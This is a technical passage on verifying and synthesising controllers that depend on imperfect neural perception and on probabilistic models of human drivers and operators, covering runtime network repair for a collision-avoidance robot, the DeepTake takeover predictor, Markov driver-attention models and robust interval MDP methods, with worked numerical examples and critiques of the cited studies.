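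One of their examples is a car approaching cones around a broken-down vehicle. A neural network estimates the distance to the cones. The car must stop in time, but if it brakes too early, the car behind will hit it. The controller first slows to a moderate speed, and starts relying on the distance estimate only when the estimate falls below a threshold.

The first controller used a threshold of 25 metres. In the simulator, the network sometimes estimated that the cones were closer than this when they were still much further away, so the car braked too early and the car behind hit it. After an update, the remaining failures all involved a broken-down vehicle of nearly the same colour as the cones. The final perception model was based on 40 counterexamples. The final controller used a threshold of 16.5 metres, and the search found no more failures.

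In a second example, a car had to stay in its lane, and 11 failed runs were enough. The targeted search found these failures, which had not appeared in uniformly random simulations.

The search can vary only what the simulator varies, such as the vehicle's colour. The perception model assumes no error wherever the search has not found one. It contains ranges of possible errors but no probabilities, because failures selected by a search do not show how often they would happen in operation. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that finding no counterexample does not guarantee safety.

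### When operation differs from the test data

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) distinguishes two ways operation can differ from the data. A new controller can take the system to different states while the network's error rates in each state stay the same, or the error rates themselves can change, for example because of snow.

A confusion matrix remains valid under a new controller only if its classes are detailed enough. The robot's class "collision course" includes both slow and fast agents, and a new controller could change how often the robot meets each kind. A new controller can also invalidate a conformal threshold. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a margin to the threshold for each new controller and assumes that designers can bound the effect of the change.

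When the error rates change, designers can measure them again and synthesise a new controller. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* automates this for the robot from the DeepDECS study. In its introductory example, the original network detects 95 per cent of collision courses, and the modelled probability of a collision-free trip is 93.5 per cent. After a shift, the network detects only 8 per cent of collision courses, and the probability falls to 78.8 per cent, which is lower than the 80 per cent for a robot that never waits.

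(With the published error rates, the model as described gives 98.7 per cent before the shift and 79.1 per cent after it. The software may contain a detail that the description leaves out.)

A monitor regularly calculates the network's accuracy on the latest 1,000 inputs. If accuracy is below 90 per cent, or if the robot violates its safety or time limits, the system starts a repair. It retrains the network with examples it got wrong, and accepts the new network if its accuracy on test data is at least 80 per cent. It then measures a new confusion matrix and uses PRISM to search for a new controller. A second copy of the network and controller runs the robot during the repair, and the two copies swap roles afterwards.

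The experiment began with a network trained on a deliberately narrow set of inputs, and recorded about 150,000 movements. It compared the method with the same system without repairs and with one whose predictions were random guesses. One test drew inputs from the whole range of possible situations, and the other used inputs that drifted over time.

| Inputs | Method | Accuracy | Trips without collision | Average time |
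|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole range | With repairs | 85.9% | 90.5% | 11.9 s |
| Whole range | Without repairs | 68.6% | 78.6% | 11.8 s |
| Whole range | Random guesses | 50.1% | 81.2% | 14.3 s |
| Drifting | With repairs | 80.2% | 91.3% | 12.0 s |
| Drifting | Without repairs | 70.6% | 82.5% | 11.8 s |
| Drifting | Random guesses | 50.0% | 84.1% | 14.4 s |

The robot was required to complete at least 90 per cent of trips without a collision, in at most 15 seconds. With repairs, it met these requirements on average. Without repairs, it was less safe than with random guesses, even though its predictions were more accurate. This is partly because random guesses make the robot wait more often.

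Both baselines are weak. The study did not test a system that retrains the network but keeps the old controller, so the results do not show how much the new controller contributes. It also did not include a simple cautious controller that waits more often.

Accuracy is also a poor indicator of when a network needs repair. In the introductory example, the original network is right for only 88 per cent of test inputs, so it would trigger a repair before any shift. A network that always predicted "clear" would pass with 91.6 per cent, although it would miss every collision course. Only the separate limit on collisions could detect this failure.

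The repair measures the network's errors again but does not update the model's figure for how common collision courses are. In the example, collision courses make up 8 per cent of inputs before the shift and 52 per cent after it, yet the model uses 25 per cent both times. If the true figure in operation were 52 per cent, the robot would finish only about 58 per cent of its trips without a collision. The new confusion matrix may also be unrepresentative, because the method adds the old network's mistakes to the data it samples from.

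### Protection before the monitor reacts

The second copy keeps the robot moving during a repair but does not make it safer, because the robot keeps using the old network and controller until the new ones are ready. The monitor must also detect the shift before the repair can begin. If accuracy suddenly drops from 95 to 70 per cent, the average over the latest 1,000 inputs falls below 90 per cent only after 200 new inputs, and the monitor may not check it immediately.

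In the experiment, the interval between checks was 1,250. If this refers to single trips, the robot in the introductory example would have about 265 collisions between two checks with the shifted network, compared with 81 before the shift.

The monitor also needs data on which predictions were wrong, which is easy to get in a simulator. With a real robot, waiting after a warning doesn't show whether it would have collided, and setting off after a wrong "clear" reveals the error through a collision.

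A fallback would help once the monitor raises an alarm. For example, the robot could wait whenever another agent is nearby, without predicting whether their paths will cross. In the DeepDECS model, this prevents all collisions, but the average trip takes 30 seconds, twice the limit in this study. Before the alarm, only measures that are always active can help, such as a low speed, an independent distance sensor or a controller that tolerates higher error rates than the designers measured.

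### Guarantees for changed conditions

Scarbro and Mangal's shield is designed to tolerate ranges of error rates. It calculates every belief about the true state that is consistent with these ranges and with what the system has observed. It allows an action only if the action is likely enough to be safe under every one of these beliefs. For example, if the required probability of safety is 0.9 and the beliefs give probabilities from 0.86 to 0.97, the shield blocks the action, even if most of the beliefs give at least 0.9.

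In four simulated case studies, this shield and its variants were safer than existing methods. The version with a proof was too slow for the largest models, and a faster one that samples possible beliefs has no such guarantee. The proof also requires the true error rates to lie within the ranges. These ranges narrow as designers collect more test data, but more data doesn't reduce the effect of snow on a camera. Collecting more data in summer therefore gives less protection in winter, unless designers widen the ranges to allow for snow.

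Designers can also test whether a guarantee still applies in a new environment. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) first verify an interval Markov model of the system in its original environment. They then collect labelled data in the new environment and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the error rates there lie within the model's ranges.

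Suppose the original guarantee holds if the network misses between 5 and 15 per cent of hazards, and all miss rates are equally likely at first. If the network misses 24 of 200 hazards in the new environment, the probability that its true miss rate lies within the range is about 87 per cent. If it misses 40 of the 200, the probability is about 2 per cent. A low probability does not always mean danger, because a network that misses only 1 per cent of hazards is also outside the range. The method works before deployment, but it does not protect a system whose surroundings change later.

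*When Environments Shift* (2026) deals with changes during operation. Its planner measures a feature of the surroundings, such as traffic density, and uses a generative model to produce synthetic data for the current value. It then recalibrates its conformal predictions with these data and adds a margin for the difference between synthetic and real behaviour. The planner can therefore adapt before it has recorded any failures of its own, but only to changes that affect the measured feature. For example, if people learn that robots stop and start walking in front of them, traffic density may stay the same.

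## Models of how people respond to a controller

A human-response model gives the probability of each possible next state of the driver, given the driver's present state and the controller's action. The controller needs these probabilities to choose between a light, a sound and a vibration, because a network that classifies the driver's present state, even perfectly, does not predict how each alert would change it.

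A confusion matrix doesn't measure how a driver responds to the controller. Two drivers can produce the same sensor readings and error rates even though one looks up at the first sound and the other stopped noticing it weeks ago.

### What DeepTake predicts

The 2021 design for the driver case relies on a network called DeepTake. In *DeepTake* (2020), Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues trained it to predict what a driver would do if the car issued a takeover request at that moment. It makes three predictions:

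| Prediction | Classes | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Takes over, or does not | 96% |
| Time until the driver has manual control | Under 2.6 s; 2.6 to 6.1 s; over 6.1 s | 93% |
| Quality, measured by how far the car moves sideways to avoid an obstacle | Under 3.5 m (stays in its lane); 3.5 to 7 m (avoids the obstacle safely); over 7 m (swerves too far) | 83% |

The data came from a simple driving simulator with a 30-inch screen, a steering wheel and pedals. Twenty people aged 18 to 30 took part, and the researchers excluded three because of missing data. While the car drove itself, the participants talked, used their phones, read articles or did arithmetic. They wore eye-tracking glasses and a sensor for pulse and skin conductance. Each participant went through 45 situations. In 18 the car sounded an alarm about 13 seconds before a real hazard, in 9 there was a hazard but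 no alarm, and in 18 the alarm was false.

DeepTake predicts only how a driver will respond to a takeover request, given the driver's condition at the time. It does not show whether an earlier alert would have improved that condition. Pakdamanian and colleagues deliberately left the alarm type out of the network's inputs because it could reveal the outcome. This is sensible for a predictor, but it means the network cannot compare one alert with another.

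The experiment could not have provided that comparison either. Its only audible alert was a single short tone, and half the tones participants heard were false alarms. People who have learned that half the alarms are false may respond differently from people whose alarms are nearly always correct.

The closest thing to a test of the alert is a comparison of hazards with and without an alarm. The car deviated less from its path when the alarm had sounded, but *DeepTake* describes the difference as not significant. The printed figures are inconsistent, because a test statistic of 7.07 would normally indicate a significant difference, but the p-value is given as 0.78.

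### New readings or new people

An alert system has to work for drivers who were not in the training data. How the researchers divided their data determines whether 96, 93 and 83 per cent are realistic for such drivers.

*DeepTake* describes two evaluation procedures. The first randomly splits the labelled data into 70 per cent for training, 15 per cent for validation and 15 per cent for testing. The second is tenfold cross-validation on the training data, with each person's data kept in a single fold. The paper does not make clear which procedure produced the headline accuracies. It describes some of them as test results, but the confusion matrices are averages over the ten rounds of cross-validation.

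The difference could be large. The 17 participants produced about two million readings, or 2,560 for each of 765 situations. If the data were divided at random by individual reading, 91 per cent of test readings would have an immediate neighbour in the training set, and neighbouring readings are almost identical. The network could then score well by recognising situations from its training set.

Dividing the data by situation would remove these near-copies, but the same people would still appear in both the training and test data. DeepTake's inputs include answers to a questionnaire that participants completed before driving. The network could use those answers to identify a participant and learn that this person usually takes over slowly. That would improve its predictions of the person's later takeovers without helping it predict how new drivers respond.

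Keeping each person in one group avoids both problems, but the sample is then 17 people rather than two million readings. If accuracy varied between people with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the average over 17 people would be uncertain by about five points either way. That margin would apply only to people like the participants, who were young and recruited through a university.

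### From a prediction to an attentiveness level

In the 2021 design, a simple rule converts DeepTake's predictions into a single attentiveness level for the controller. If the network predicts that the driver would not take over, the driver counts as inattentive. Otherwise the level depends on the predicted takeover time and quality and on the car's speed, because a response quick enough at 20 km/h may be too slow at 60 km/h.

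Errors in the three predictions can add up. At the reported accuracies, all three are correct in 72 to 83 per cent of cases, depending on how often the errors occur together. A prediction that is off by one class may still lead to the same level, so the accuracy of the level needs to be measured separately.

The design also lowers the level when the sensor readings fall in a region where the network has not been verified as robust. This protects against some missed lapses, but it also gives attentive drivers more alerts.

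Calinescu and colleagues consider DeepTake's accuracy sufficient because the cars it is intended for can keep themselves safe, if necessary by stopping. This is a good argument against demanding a perfect network, but it does not cover every error. If the network wrongly classifies a driver as attentive, the driver receives no alert, and the mistake becomes apparent only when a takeover request goes unanswered. The car then has to stop, which the alerts were meant to prevent. Their definition of the problem gives stopping a risk above zero, but no state in their Markov model represents a stopped car.

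### The driver as a Markov chain

The 2021 model has three attentiveness levels, two alerts and two speeds. The controller acts when the driver's level changes, and a timer also activates it at intervals while the driver is not fully attentive, so that it can try something else. Once the driver is attentive again, it switches off all alerts and returns to normal speed. The controller is designed to balance risk, nuisance and progress with the journey. It needs one of eight responses for every combination of level, alerts and speed in which the driver is not attentive, which gives 8¹⁶ possible controllers, or about 280 trillion. EvoChecker took 99 seconds to find a close approximation of the best ones for a four-hour drive.

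That model runs in continuous time and assumes the controller receives the driver's true level. The later DeepDECS version checks the driver every four seconds, includes the network's errors, and replaces the two alerts and choice of speed with three alerts.

Without alerts, an attentive driver has a 0.00225 probability of a lapse at each check, and so stays attentive for an average of 444 checks, or about 30 minutes. About 22 per cent of drivers would get through a 45-minute drive without a lapse.

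With all three alerts on, an inattentive driver remains inattentive from one check to the next with probability 0.809. The driver therefore stays inattentive for an average of 1/0.191, or 5.2, checks, which is about 21 seconds.

Besides setting these averages, a Markov chain assumes that an attentive driver's chance of a lapse is the same after two minutes as after two hours, so it cannot represent growing tiredness unless the designers add tiredness to the state. It also assumes that drivers' recovery times follow a particular distribution.

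That distribution may not suit real drivers. Imagine a population in which nine lapses out of ten are brief distractions that last 10 seconds on average under all alerts, while the tenth is drowsiness that lasts two minutes. The overall average is again 21 seconds, but the course of events is different:

| Time since the alerts began | Still inattentive, with probability 0.809 per check | Still inattentive, in the mixed population |
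|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 81% | 64% |
| 16 s | 43% | 20% |
| 32 s | 18% | 9% |
| 60 s | 4% | 6% |
| 120 s | 0.2% | 4% |

The chain overstates how many lapses last 15 seconds and almost rules out those that last two minutes. A limit on expected risk would not reveal this error, because the average time spent inattentive is the same, but the error matters for the fallback. The United Kingdom's consultation on automated lane keeping proposed giving inattentive drivers 15 seconds to improve before the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre. Roughly half of these lapses would last that long in the chain, compared with about a fifth in the mixed population, where many of the drivers still inattentive would be too drowsy for another few seconds of alerts to help.

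Designers can split the inattentive level into "distracted" and "drowsy" to represent the mixed population. The controller could then use a failed alert as evidence of the driver's state, since a driver who has ignored an alert for half a minute is probably drowsy. This requires data on how each group responds, and either a network that can distinguish the two groups or a controller with some memory.

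### Data for 48 probabilities

Three levels and eight alert combinations give 24 situations. Each situation needs a probability for each of the three possible next levels. Because these add up to 1, only two per situation have to be estimated, which makes 48 for the whole model.

Calinescu and colleagues cite studies of response times, drowsiness and the influence of traffic, but note that these contain little data on how long drivers take to become inattentive. The figure of 0.99775 depends on that time, so its five decimal places do not indicate precise measurement.

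Measuring it would take a long time. If lapses occur every 30 minutes, observers need about 50 hours of attentive driving to record 100 of them. Even then, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average time to a lapse would run from 24 to 36 minutes, assuming that the lapses are independent. Testing each of the eight alert combinations on 100 natural lapses would take about 400 hours.

The DeepTake sessions lasted about an hour per person and contained a takeover situation every 80 seconds on average, so attention had no time to fade naturally over half an hour. Experimenters can save time by distracting people, for example with a reading task, as Pakdamanian and colleagues did. The recovery times they measure then apply to drivers who were reading. A driver whose mind has wandered or who is falling asleep may respond differently to the same vibration.

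Recordings from ordinary cars would provide many more hours of data. Calinescu and colleagues compare such recording to the black boxes that insurers install for new drivers. The recordings could come from a whole fleet or from one driver, whose controller could then use probabilities estimated for that driver. They would contain only the sensor readings and the network's classifications, not the driver's true attentiveness. If the network often misclassifies a glance at the mirror as a lapse, the estimated model will show drivers who lapse often and recover quickly, regardless of the alerts' effect. Designers would have to correct for the errors recorded in the network's confusion matrix before using such data.

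### Risk, nuisance and the cost of false warnings

A 45-minute drive has 675 checks. The driver's limits of 100 points for risk and 6,000 for nuisance therefore allow an average of 0.15 and 8.9 points per check, respectively.

Adding up points makes thirty separate four-second alerts count the same as one two-minute alert, although most drivers would probably find the thirty alerts more irritating, or at least irritating in a different way.

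Calinescu and colleagues found that run-time checks improved the robot's controllers and that assuming every prediction was correct gave misleading results. A small model shows how much the checks and the assumption can each matter for a driver.

The model uses the two published probabilities, and everything else in it is simplified or invented. The driver is either attentive or inattentive. An inattentive driver recovers by the next check with probability 0.191 with all alerts on, 0.06 with a light alone and 0.02 without alerts. All alerts together add 10 points of nuisance per check, and the light alone adds 2. The network misses 20 per cent of inattentive drivers and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of attentive ones. When a run-time check is available, three quarters of the false alarms and a fifth of the correct warnings fail it.

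| Controller | Inattentive checks in 45 minutes | Nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts whenever the driver is really inattentive | 7.8 | 78 |
| All alerts after every warning from the network | 9.5 | 409 |
| The same, but a lapse that the network misses once stays missed | 20 | 389 |
| All alerts after warnings that pass the check, the light alone after the others | 10.9 | 206 |

Designers who assume that the network is always right expect the results in the first row but get those in the second. The driver is inattentive for slightly longer than they calculated, and the nuisance is five times as high. With a nuisance limit of 100, their controller would meet the requirement in their calculations but produce four times the permitted nuisance on the road.

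Nearly all the extra nuisance comes from false alarms, because the driver is attentive at about 665 of the 675 checks. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent therefore produces 33 needless alerts, compared with fewer than eight justified ones. Even at 95 per cent accuracy, four out of five alerts go to a driver who is already watching the road.

The run-time check halves the nuisance, but the driver is inattentive for about six seconds longer per drive. Neither controller is better on both counts, so both could be Pareto-optimal. The limits determine which one a synthesis tool may return.

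In the third row the network's errors persist, for example because it does not recognise drowsiness in a particular driver. The time spent inattentive is more than double that with independent misses, but the nuisance hardly changes, so driver complaints would not reveal the problem.

### When drivers learn from the alerts

In all these calculations, an alert has the same effect on its hundredth use as on its first. Real drivers may get used to it, especially if most alerts are unnecessary.

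If each false alarm lowers the chance of recovery under all alerts by 1 per cent of its current value, the 33 false alarms in a single drive cut that chance from 0.191 to 0.137 and lengthen the average lapse under all alerts from 21 to 29 seconds. After five drives, the average lapse lasts nearly two minutes. The network and the decision rule have not changed, so retesting them would not reveal the problem.

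The controller that uses the run-time check has a further advantage if a light alone does no such damage. It gives only about eight needless full alerts per drive, so after five drives the average lapse under all alerts lasts 32 seconds. A model with fixed probabilities leaves out this benefit, so it may lead designers to choose a controller that gives too many alerts.

In this way, the network's errors change the person the response model describes. Designers can represent this by adding a level of trust to the driver's state, for example high, medium or low, which falls after needless alerts and recovers slowly. Using three levels triples the number of driver states, and measuring how quickly trust falls requires following the same people for weeks.

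Another option is to re-estimate the probabilities during use. Calinescu and colleagues suggest synthesising a new controller when a driver's rates have changed significantly. This would be slow for a single driver. At 1.5 lapses per drive, collecting 100 lapses takes 67 drives, and the driver may have changed again by then. A fleet collects them much faster, but the estimates describe the average driver.

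### Models fitted to behaviour

A hidden Markov model represents a person as moving between a few states that nobody can observe directly. Each state produces typical measurements, such as certain steering movements. A fitting procedure estimates the states and the transitions between them from recordings, so the designer does not have to choose the states in advance.

In *Using Multilevel Hidden Markov Models to Understand Driver Hazard Avoidance*, Wang, Parikh and Jeon applied these models to drivers who had just taken over from an automated car and had to avoid a stationary hazard. They compared models with three, four and five states. The three-state model fitted best, and they named its states approaching, negotiating and recovering. Its estimates are also more reliable than those of the five-state model, because it has six free transition probabilities rather than 20.

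The result points to a gap in the alert model. DeepTake counts a takeover as complete when the driver presses two buttons on the steering wheel, but the hazard may still be ahead at that point. A response model of the whole handover would continue through these three phases and assign a risk to each. However, a good fit only shows that the model describes what drivers did in the recorded situations. To predict the effect of a different alert, the model also needs transitions that depend on the alert, and data in which the alert varied.

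Reinforcement learning offers another representation. It produces a table of action values, which are numbers for how worthwhile each action is in each situation. If Q(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s, a common rule gives the probability that a person chooses a as

exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b)),

where the sum covers all available actions and β describes how consistently the person picks the best one. For a pedestrian who values walking on at 2 and waiting at 1, the probability of walking on is 0.73 with β = 1 and 0.95 with β = 3. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2018), in *Model Checking for Safe Navigation Among Humans*, turned learned models of human behaviour into a Markov decision process in which the robot's moves remain open choices, so that a model checker could search for a good strategy.

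Unlike the driver chain, such a table gives a reason for each action. If a robot blocks the shortest path, the values change and so do the predicted choices, even in situations that were never recorded. The prediction assumes that the person still wants the same things, so it may be wrong for someone who is curious about the robot and walks towards it.

### Models built from psychology

A cognitive architecture is a computer model of how people perceive, remember and decide, which psychologists develop from many different experiments. ACT-R, one of the best known, represents skills as if-then rules. Only one rule can act at a time, so a simulated driver who is checking the mirror cannot correct the steering at the same moment. Such a model can produce late reactions without any data on how late drivers react in that particular car.

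Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska (2019) used a driver model built in ACT-R in *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Based on a Cognitive Architecture*. The driver's position, speed and other quantities vary continuously, so they converted the model into a Markov process with a finite number of states. They then verified the driver's behaviour on a multi-lane motorway and synthesised an assistance system for it, in two case studies with different driving conditions. The guarantee applies to the simulated driver. That real drivers will accept the system's help is a separate assumption, which the experiments behind ACT-R do not necessarily support.

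For some controllers, the model of the person needs only a few features. *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2016) considers a drone that surveys a road network with a remote operator. The model includes the operator's workload, proficiency and fatigue, and the best mission plan depends on them.

For example, suppose an operator identifies objects correctly nine times in ten when fresh but only seven times in ten after ten tasks, and one of 20 locations is much more important than the others. A plan that ignores fatigue may leave this location until last because it is furthest away, while one that includes fatigue would visit it early. The controller's decisions tire the operator, and the model includes this effect in its state, unlike the driver chain. Where the operator's behaviour was too uncertain for fixed probabilities,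 Feng and colleagues used a two-player game that treats the operator's choices as an opponent's.

### Differences between people

The models so far mostly describe a typical person, but people also have habits that last for months. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2015) studied such habits in *A Data-Driven Behavior Modeling and Analysis Framework for Diabetic Patients on Insulin Pumps*. After the user enters the carbohydrates in a meal, the insulin pumps they studied suggest a dose, which the user can accept or change. Users can also give themselves extra insulin at any time.

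Chen and colleagues used machine learning to extract patterns from the records of 55 patients, covering when and how much they ate, how far they trusted the suggested doses and how they made corrections. They combined these patterns with a model of each patient's glucose levels and analysed the combined model with a probabilistic model checker. In these calculations, switching from one type of behaviour to another could significantly improve a patient's glucose control. No patient changed behaviour for the study, so the improvement depends on the glucose model and on the assumption that people can adopt a new habit.

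The trust patterns correspond to the part of the driver model with the least data. Each suggested dose is an intervention by a machine, and the pump's record shows whether the user followed it. An alert system could similarly record where the driver was looking a few seconds after each alert. With enough drivers, designers could then find out whether 0.809 is typical of most people or an average of drivers who respond at once and drivers who hardly respond at all.

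## Checking a controller when the human model is uncertain

In the DeepDECS driver model, an inattentive driver under all three alerts recovers by the next check with probability 0.191. A controller that meets its limits with this figure may still exceed them on the road, for several different reasons:

| Uncertainty | Example | How designers can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in one person's behaviour | The same driver recovers after 4 seconds one day and after 40 seconds the next | Ordinary probabilistic model checking, which already includes it |
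| Ignorance of the true probability | The estimate of 0.191 comes from few observations, and the true value is 0.1 | Analyse every value that fits the data |
| Differences between people | Most drivers recover quickly, but a few hardly respond | Analyse each group separately and estimate how common it is |
| Change over time | A driver gets used to the alerts | Monitor the driver's responses during use |
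| Wrong model structure | Recovery becomes less likely the longer a lapse lasts | Compare the model's predictions with data that played no part in building it |

Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a range of probabilities in a model can have causes other than a lack of data, so designers have to decide separately whether more data could narrow it.

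### A driver with two states

The following calculation, which is an illustration and not a result from a study, shows how much an error in the recovery probability matters. In it, the driver is either attentive or inattentive, the network's predictions are always right, and the controller turns on all alerts during every lapse. At each check, an attentive driver lapses with probability a = 0.00225 and an inattentive one recovers with probability r. Each check at which the driver is inattentive adds 4 points of risk, and the limit is 100 points for a 45-minute drive of 675 checks.

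In the long run, lapses begin as often as they end. If q is the share of checks at which the driver is inattentive, then (1 − q)a = qr, which gives q = a / (a + r). The expected risk per drive is therefore

675 × 4 × a / (a + r) = 6.075 / (0.00225 + r).

A driver who starts out attentive has a slightly lower risk. For larger models, a parametric model checker derives such formulas automatically. In the robot example at the start, the unknown was a choice made by the controller, but r is a property of the driver that designers can only estimate.

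| Probability of recovery per check (r) | Expected risk per drive |
|---|---|
| 0.191 | 31 |
| 0.1 | 59 |
| 0.05 | 116 |
| 0.02 | 273 |

The controller meets the limit as long as r is at least 0.0585, which is 26 times the lapse probability. The estimate of r, 0.191, could be three times too high and the controller would still meet the limit. If drivers lapsed twice as often, r would have to be at least 0.117.

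By Hoeffding's formula, about 105 independent observations with a recovery rate of 0.191 are enough to rule out rates below 0.0585 with 95 per cent confidence. Each observation is one check of an inattentive driver, so 105 observations cover about 20 lapses. An exact binomial calculation needs only about 26 observations.

This is encouraging, but checks within one lapse are independent only if the model is right. If a drowsy driver tends to ignore the alert at every check, the 20 lapses may contain little more information than 20 independent observations.

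### Choosing a controller for a range of values

In the earlier example with invented figures, a light alone gave a recovery probability of 0.06 and added 2 points of nuisance for the driver per check, compared with 10 for all alerts. Suppose we know from the data only that the true recovery probability is between 0.04 and 0.08 with the light, and between 0.13 and 0.25 with all alerts.

| Controller | Risk with the estimated values | Highest risk within the ranges | Nuisance with the estimated values |
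|---|---|---|---|
| Light alone | 98 | 144 | 49 |
| All alerts at a random quarter of inattentive checks, light alone at the others | 64 | 94 | 64 |
| All alerts | 31 | 46 | 79 |

If designers use only the estimates and ask for the least annoying controller that meets the risk limit of 100, synthesis returns the light alone. This controller violates the limit if the light is even 3 per cent less effective than estimated. Such results are to be expected, because minimising nuisance pushes the controller towards the risk limit.

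Robust synthesis looks for controller settings x that meet the requirement for every possible value y of the human parameters:

find x such that Risk(x, y) ≤ 100 for all y in the range.

The light alone fails this check, and the mixed controller passes. Suilen and colleagues explain that the usual question for parametric decision processes has the opposite order: whether there is a parameter value for which the requirement holds under every strategy. A positive answer would be of little use here, because it might apply only to an unusually responsive driver.

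In this example, designers only have to check the lowest recovery probabilities, since faster recovery always reduces risk. In a larger model, where one parameter can have opposite effects in different places, the worst value may lie between the ends of its range, and checking a few sample values could miss it.

### Worst-case value iteration

To find a controller's guaranteed performance in an interval Markov model, the model checker assumes that the probabilities take the worst values their ranges allow. Suilen and colleagues give the method for rewards. For a cost such as risk, let W_n(s) be the best guarantee from state s with n checks left, with W_0(s) = 0. Then

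W_{n+1}(s) = min_a [ c(s, a) + max_P Σ P(s′) W_n(s′) ],

where c(s, a) is the risk added at this check, the minimum covers the controller's actions a, and the maximum covers all distributions P that the ranges allow for that state and action.

The maximum is easy to compute. Suppose an inattentive driver stays inattentive with probability between 0.70 and 0.90, becomes semi-attentive with probability between 0.05 and 0.20, and becomes attentive with probability between 0.02 and 0.15. The lower bounds add up to 0.77, which leaves 0.23 to distribute. The program assigns as much of this as possible to the most dangerous state, so "inattentive" rises by 0.20 to its maximum of 0.90. The remaining 0.03 raises "semi-attentive" to 0.08, and "attentive" stays at 0.02.

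The controller then takes the action with the lowest worst-case total. The calculation takes only slightly longer than ordinary value iteration, and PRISM and Storm can analyse basic interval models.

### A fixed unknown or a new worst case at every step

Worst-case value iteration chooses the worst probabilities separately for each state and action, but a real person may have one habit that the designers don't know. Assuming a new worst case each time can then make the result much too cautious.

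Suppose a robot meets the same person twice in a corridor. The person steps to the robot's left with an unknown probability p between 0.3 and 0.7, and otherwise to its right. The robot passes on the left at the first meeting and on the right at the second. The person therefore blocks it with probability p the first time and 1 − p the second time.

If p is the same at both meetings, the expected number of blocked passes is p + (1 − p) = 1, whatever p is. If p can change between meetings, the worst case is 0.7 at the first and 0.3 at the second, which gives an expected number of 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The probability that the person blocks both passes is at most 0.25 with a fixed p and 0.49 with a varying one, so a person with a steady habit cannot produce either of the higher figures.

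*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses an example of the same form, in which one unknown probability helps one action and harms the other. The extra caution arises because the calculation treats this single unknown as two. The two-state driver model has no such difference, because slow recovery is always bad and so the worst value is the same at every check. Suilen and colleagues cite a general result that a fixed and a varying worst case give the same value if the ranges for different states and actions are independent and neither side uses memory.

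The independence assumption, called rectangularity, makes the calculation fast. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) explains that dropping it makes the results less conservative but the problem harder. According to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), step-by-step methods such as value iteration work in general only if the probabilities in different states are independent.

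A compromise is to split the range of p and apply the fast method to each part. If p is between 0.3 and 0.5, the bound for the two meetings is 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2. The bound is the same for p between 0.5 and 0.7. With four equal parts, it falls to 1.1, close to the true value of 1. But the number of combinations of parts to check grows quickly with the number of unknown habits.

If a person's habit is fixed, a controller can also benefit from remembering past meetings. A robot that has seen the person step left at nine of ten meetings can pass on the right from then on. If the worst case instead allows the person's behaviour to change freely between meetings, the first ten meetings provide no information about the eleventh, so a controller designed for that case gains nothing from learning.

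Neither assumption fits people perfectly. A driver's response to a sound may be stable for weeks and then weaken, but it does not switch between the two ends of a range every four seconds. Grand-Clément's notes also cover models in between, including one called "lightning does not strike twice", which limits how many probabilities can take bad values.

### Uncertainty sets from recorded drivers

In *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior*, Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2014) applied this approach to people in a driving simulator. Participants drove four courses while a camera recorded their posture. A phone distracted them by prompting them to answer calls or write messages as they drove.

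The researchers sorted the recordings into 150 kinds of situation by the road ahead and the driver's pose. They predicted the car's path over the next 1.2 seconds from the steering in each kind, and used the shares of paths that stayed in the lane, moved to the other lane or left the road as the transition probabilities. They then modelled a stretch of road with a right turn and a left turn, and calculated the highest and lowest probabilities of leaving the road, with and without an obstacle.

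They compared three ways of treating the estimates. One used them as exact values. Another put an interval around each estimate p, running from CL × p to (2 − CL) × p, where CL is a confidence level. With CL = 0.95, an estimate of 0.2 becomes 0.19 to 0.21. The third used a likelihood set, which contains every distribution f that explains the observed counts h well enough:

Σ h(s′) log f(s′) ≥ β.

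A lower β allows more distributions. The exact values gave a much lower probability of leaving the road than the other two methods, and Sadigh and colleagues consider them potentially too optimistic. The intervals gave the highest probabilities, which they consider potentially too conservative. They preferred the likelihood set, whose results lay in between.

The models are compared with each other rather than with new drives, so the comparison shows which method is most cautious but not which is most accurate. The intervals also do not depend on the amount of data. An estimate of 0.2 gets the same interval whether it comes from ten paths or a thousand, and an outcome that never occurred in the recordings gets an interval of zero to zero.

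In the formulas as printed, raising the confidence level shrinks both kinds of set, whereas in ordinary statistics a higher confidence level requires a larger set. The confidence level here is better understood as a measure of trust in the data. By ordinary statistical theory, a likelihood set calculated from the printed formula at 95 per cent would contain the true probabilities far less than 95 per cent of the time.

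The differences between people are the most useful result for an alert controller. Each participant had a separate model, and distraction made all of them more likely to leave the road, but by different amounts. Of the three participants with detailed results, one often ended up in the left lane and another rarely braked, so a model of their average would describe none of the three well.

### Probabilities for the unknown probability

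An interval treats all the values it contains alike. Bayesian analysis instead gives each possible value a probability, which depends on the data and on a prior, meaning what designers believed before they had the data. If a driver recovers at k of n inattentive checks, then

P(r | data) ∝ P(r) × rᵏ × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Suppose a driver recovers at three of 30 checks, and the designers initially treated all values of r between 0 and 1 as equally likely. There is then about a 10 per cent probability that this driver's r is below 0.0585, which would mean the controller violates the risk limit. Hoeffding's interval for the same data runs from 0 to 0.35, so it neither confirms nor rules out a violation.

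With so little data, the result depends heavily on the prior. Treating all values as equally likely means assuming that only about 6 per cent of drivers are below 0.0585. Designers who have records from other drivers can use them to form a better prior, provided the new driver comes from the same population.

### One driver in twenty

Suppose that 19 drivers in 20 recover with probability 0.191 per check, and that one in 20 is slow and recovers with probability 0.02. The average risk per drive is 44, less than half the limit of 100, but for the slow drivers it is 273. The average would stay below the limit even if 28 per cent of drivers were slow.

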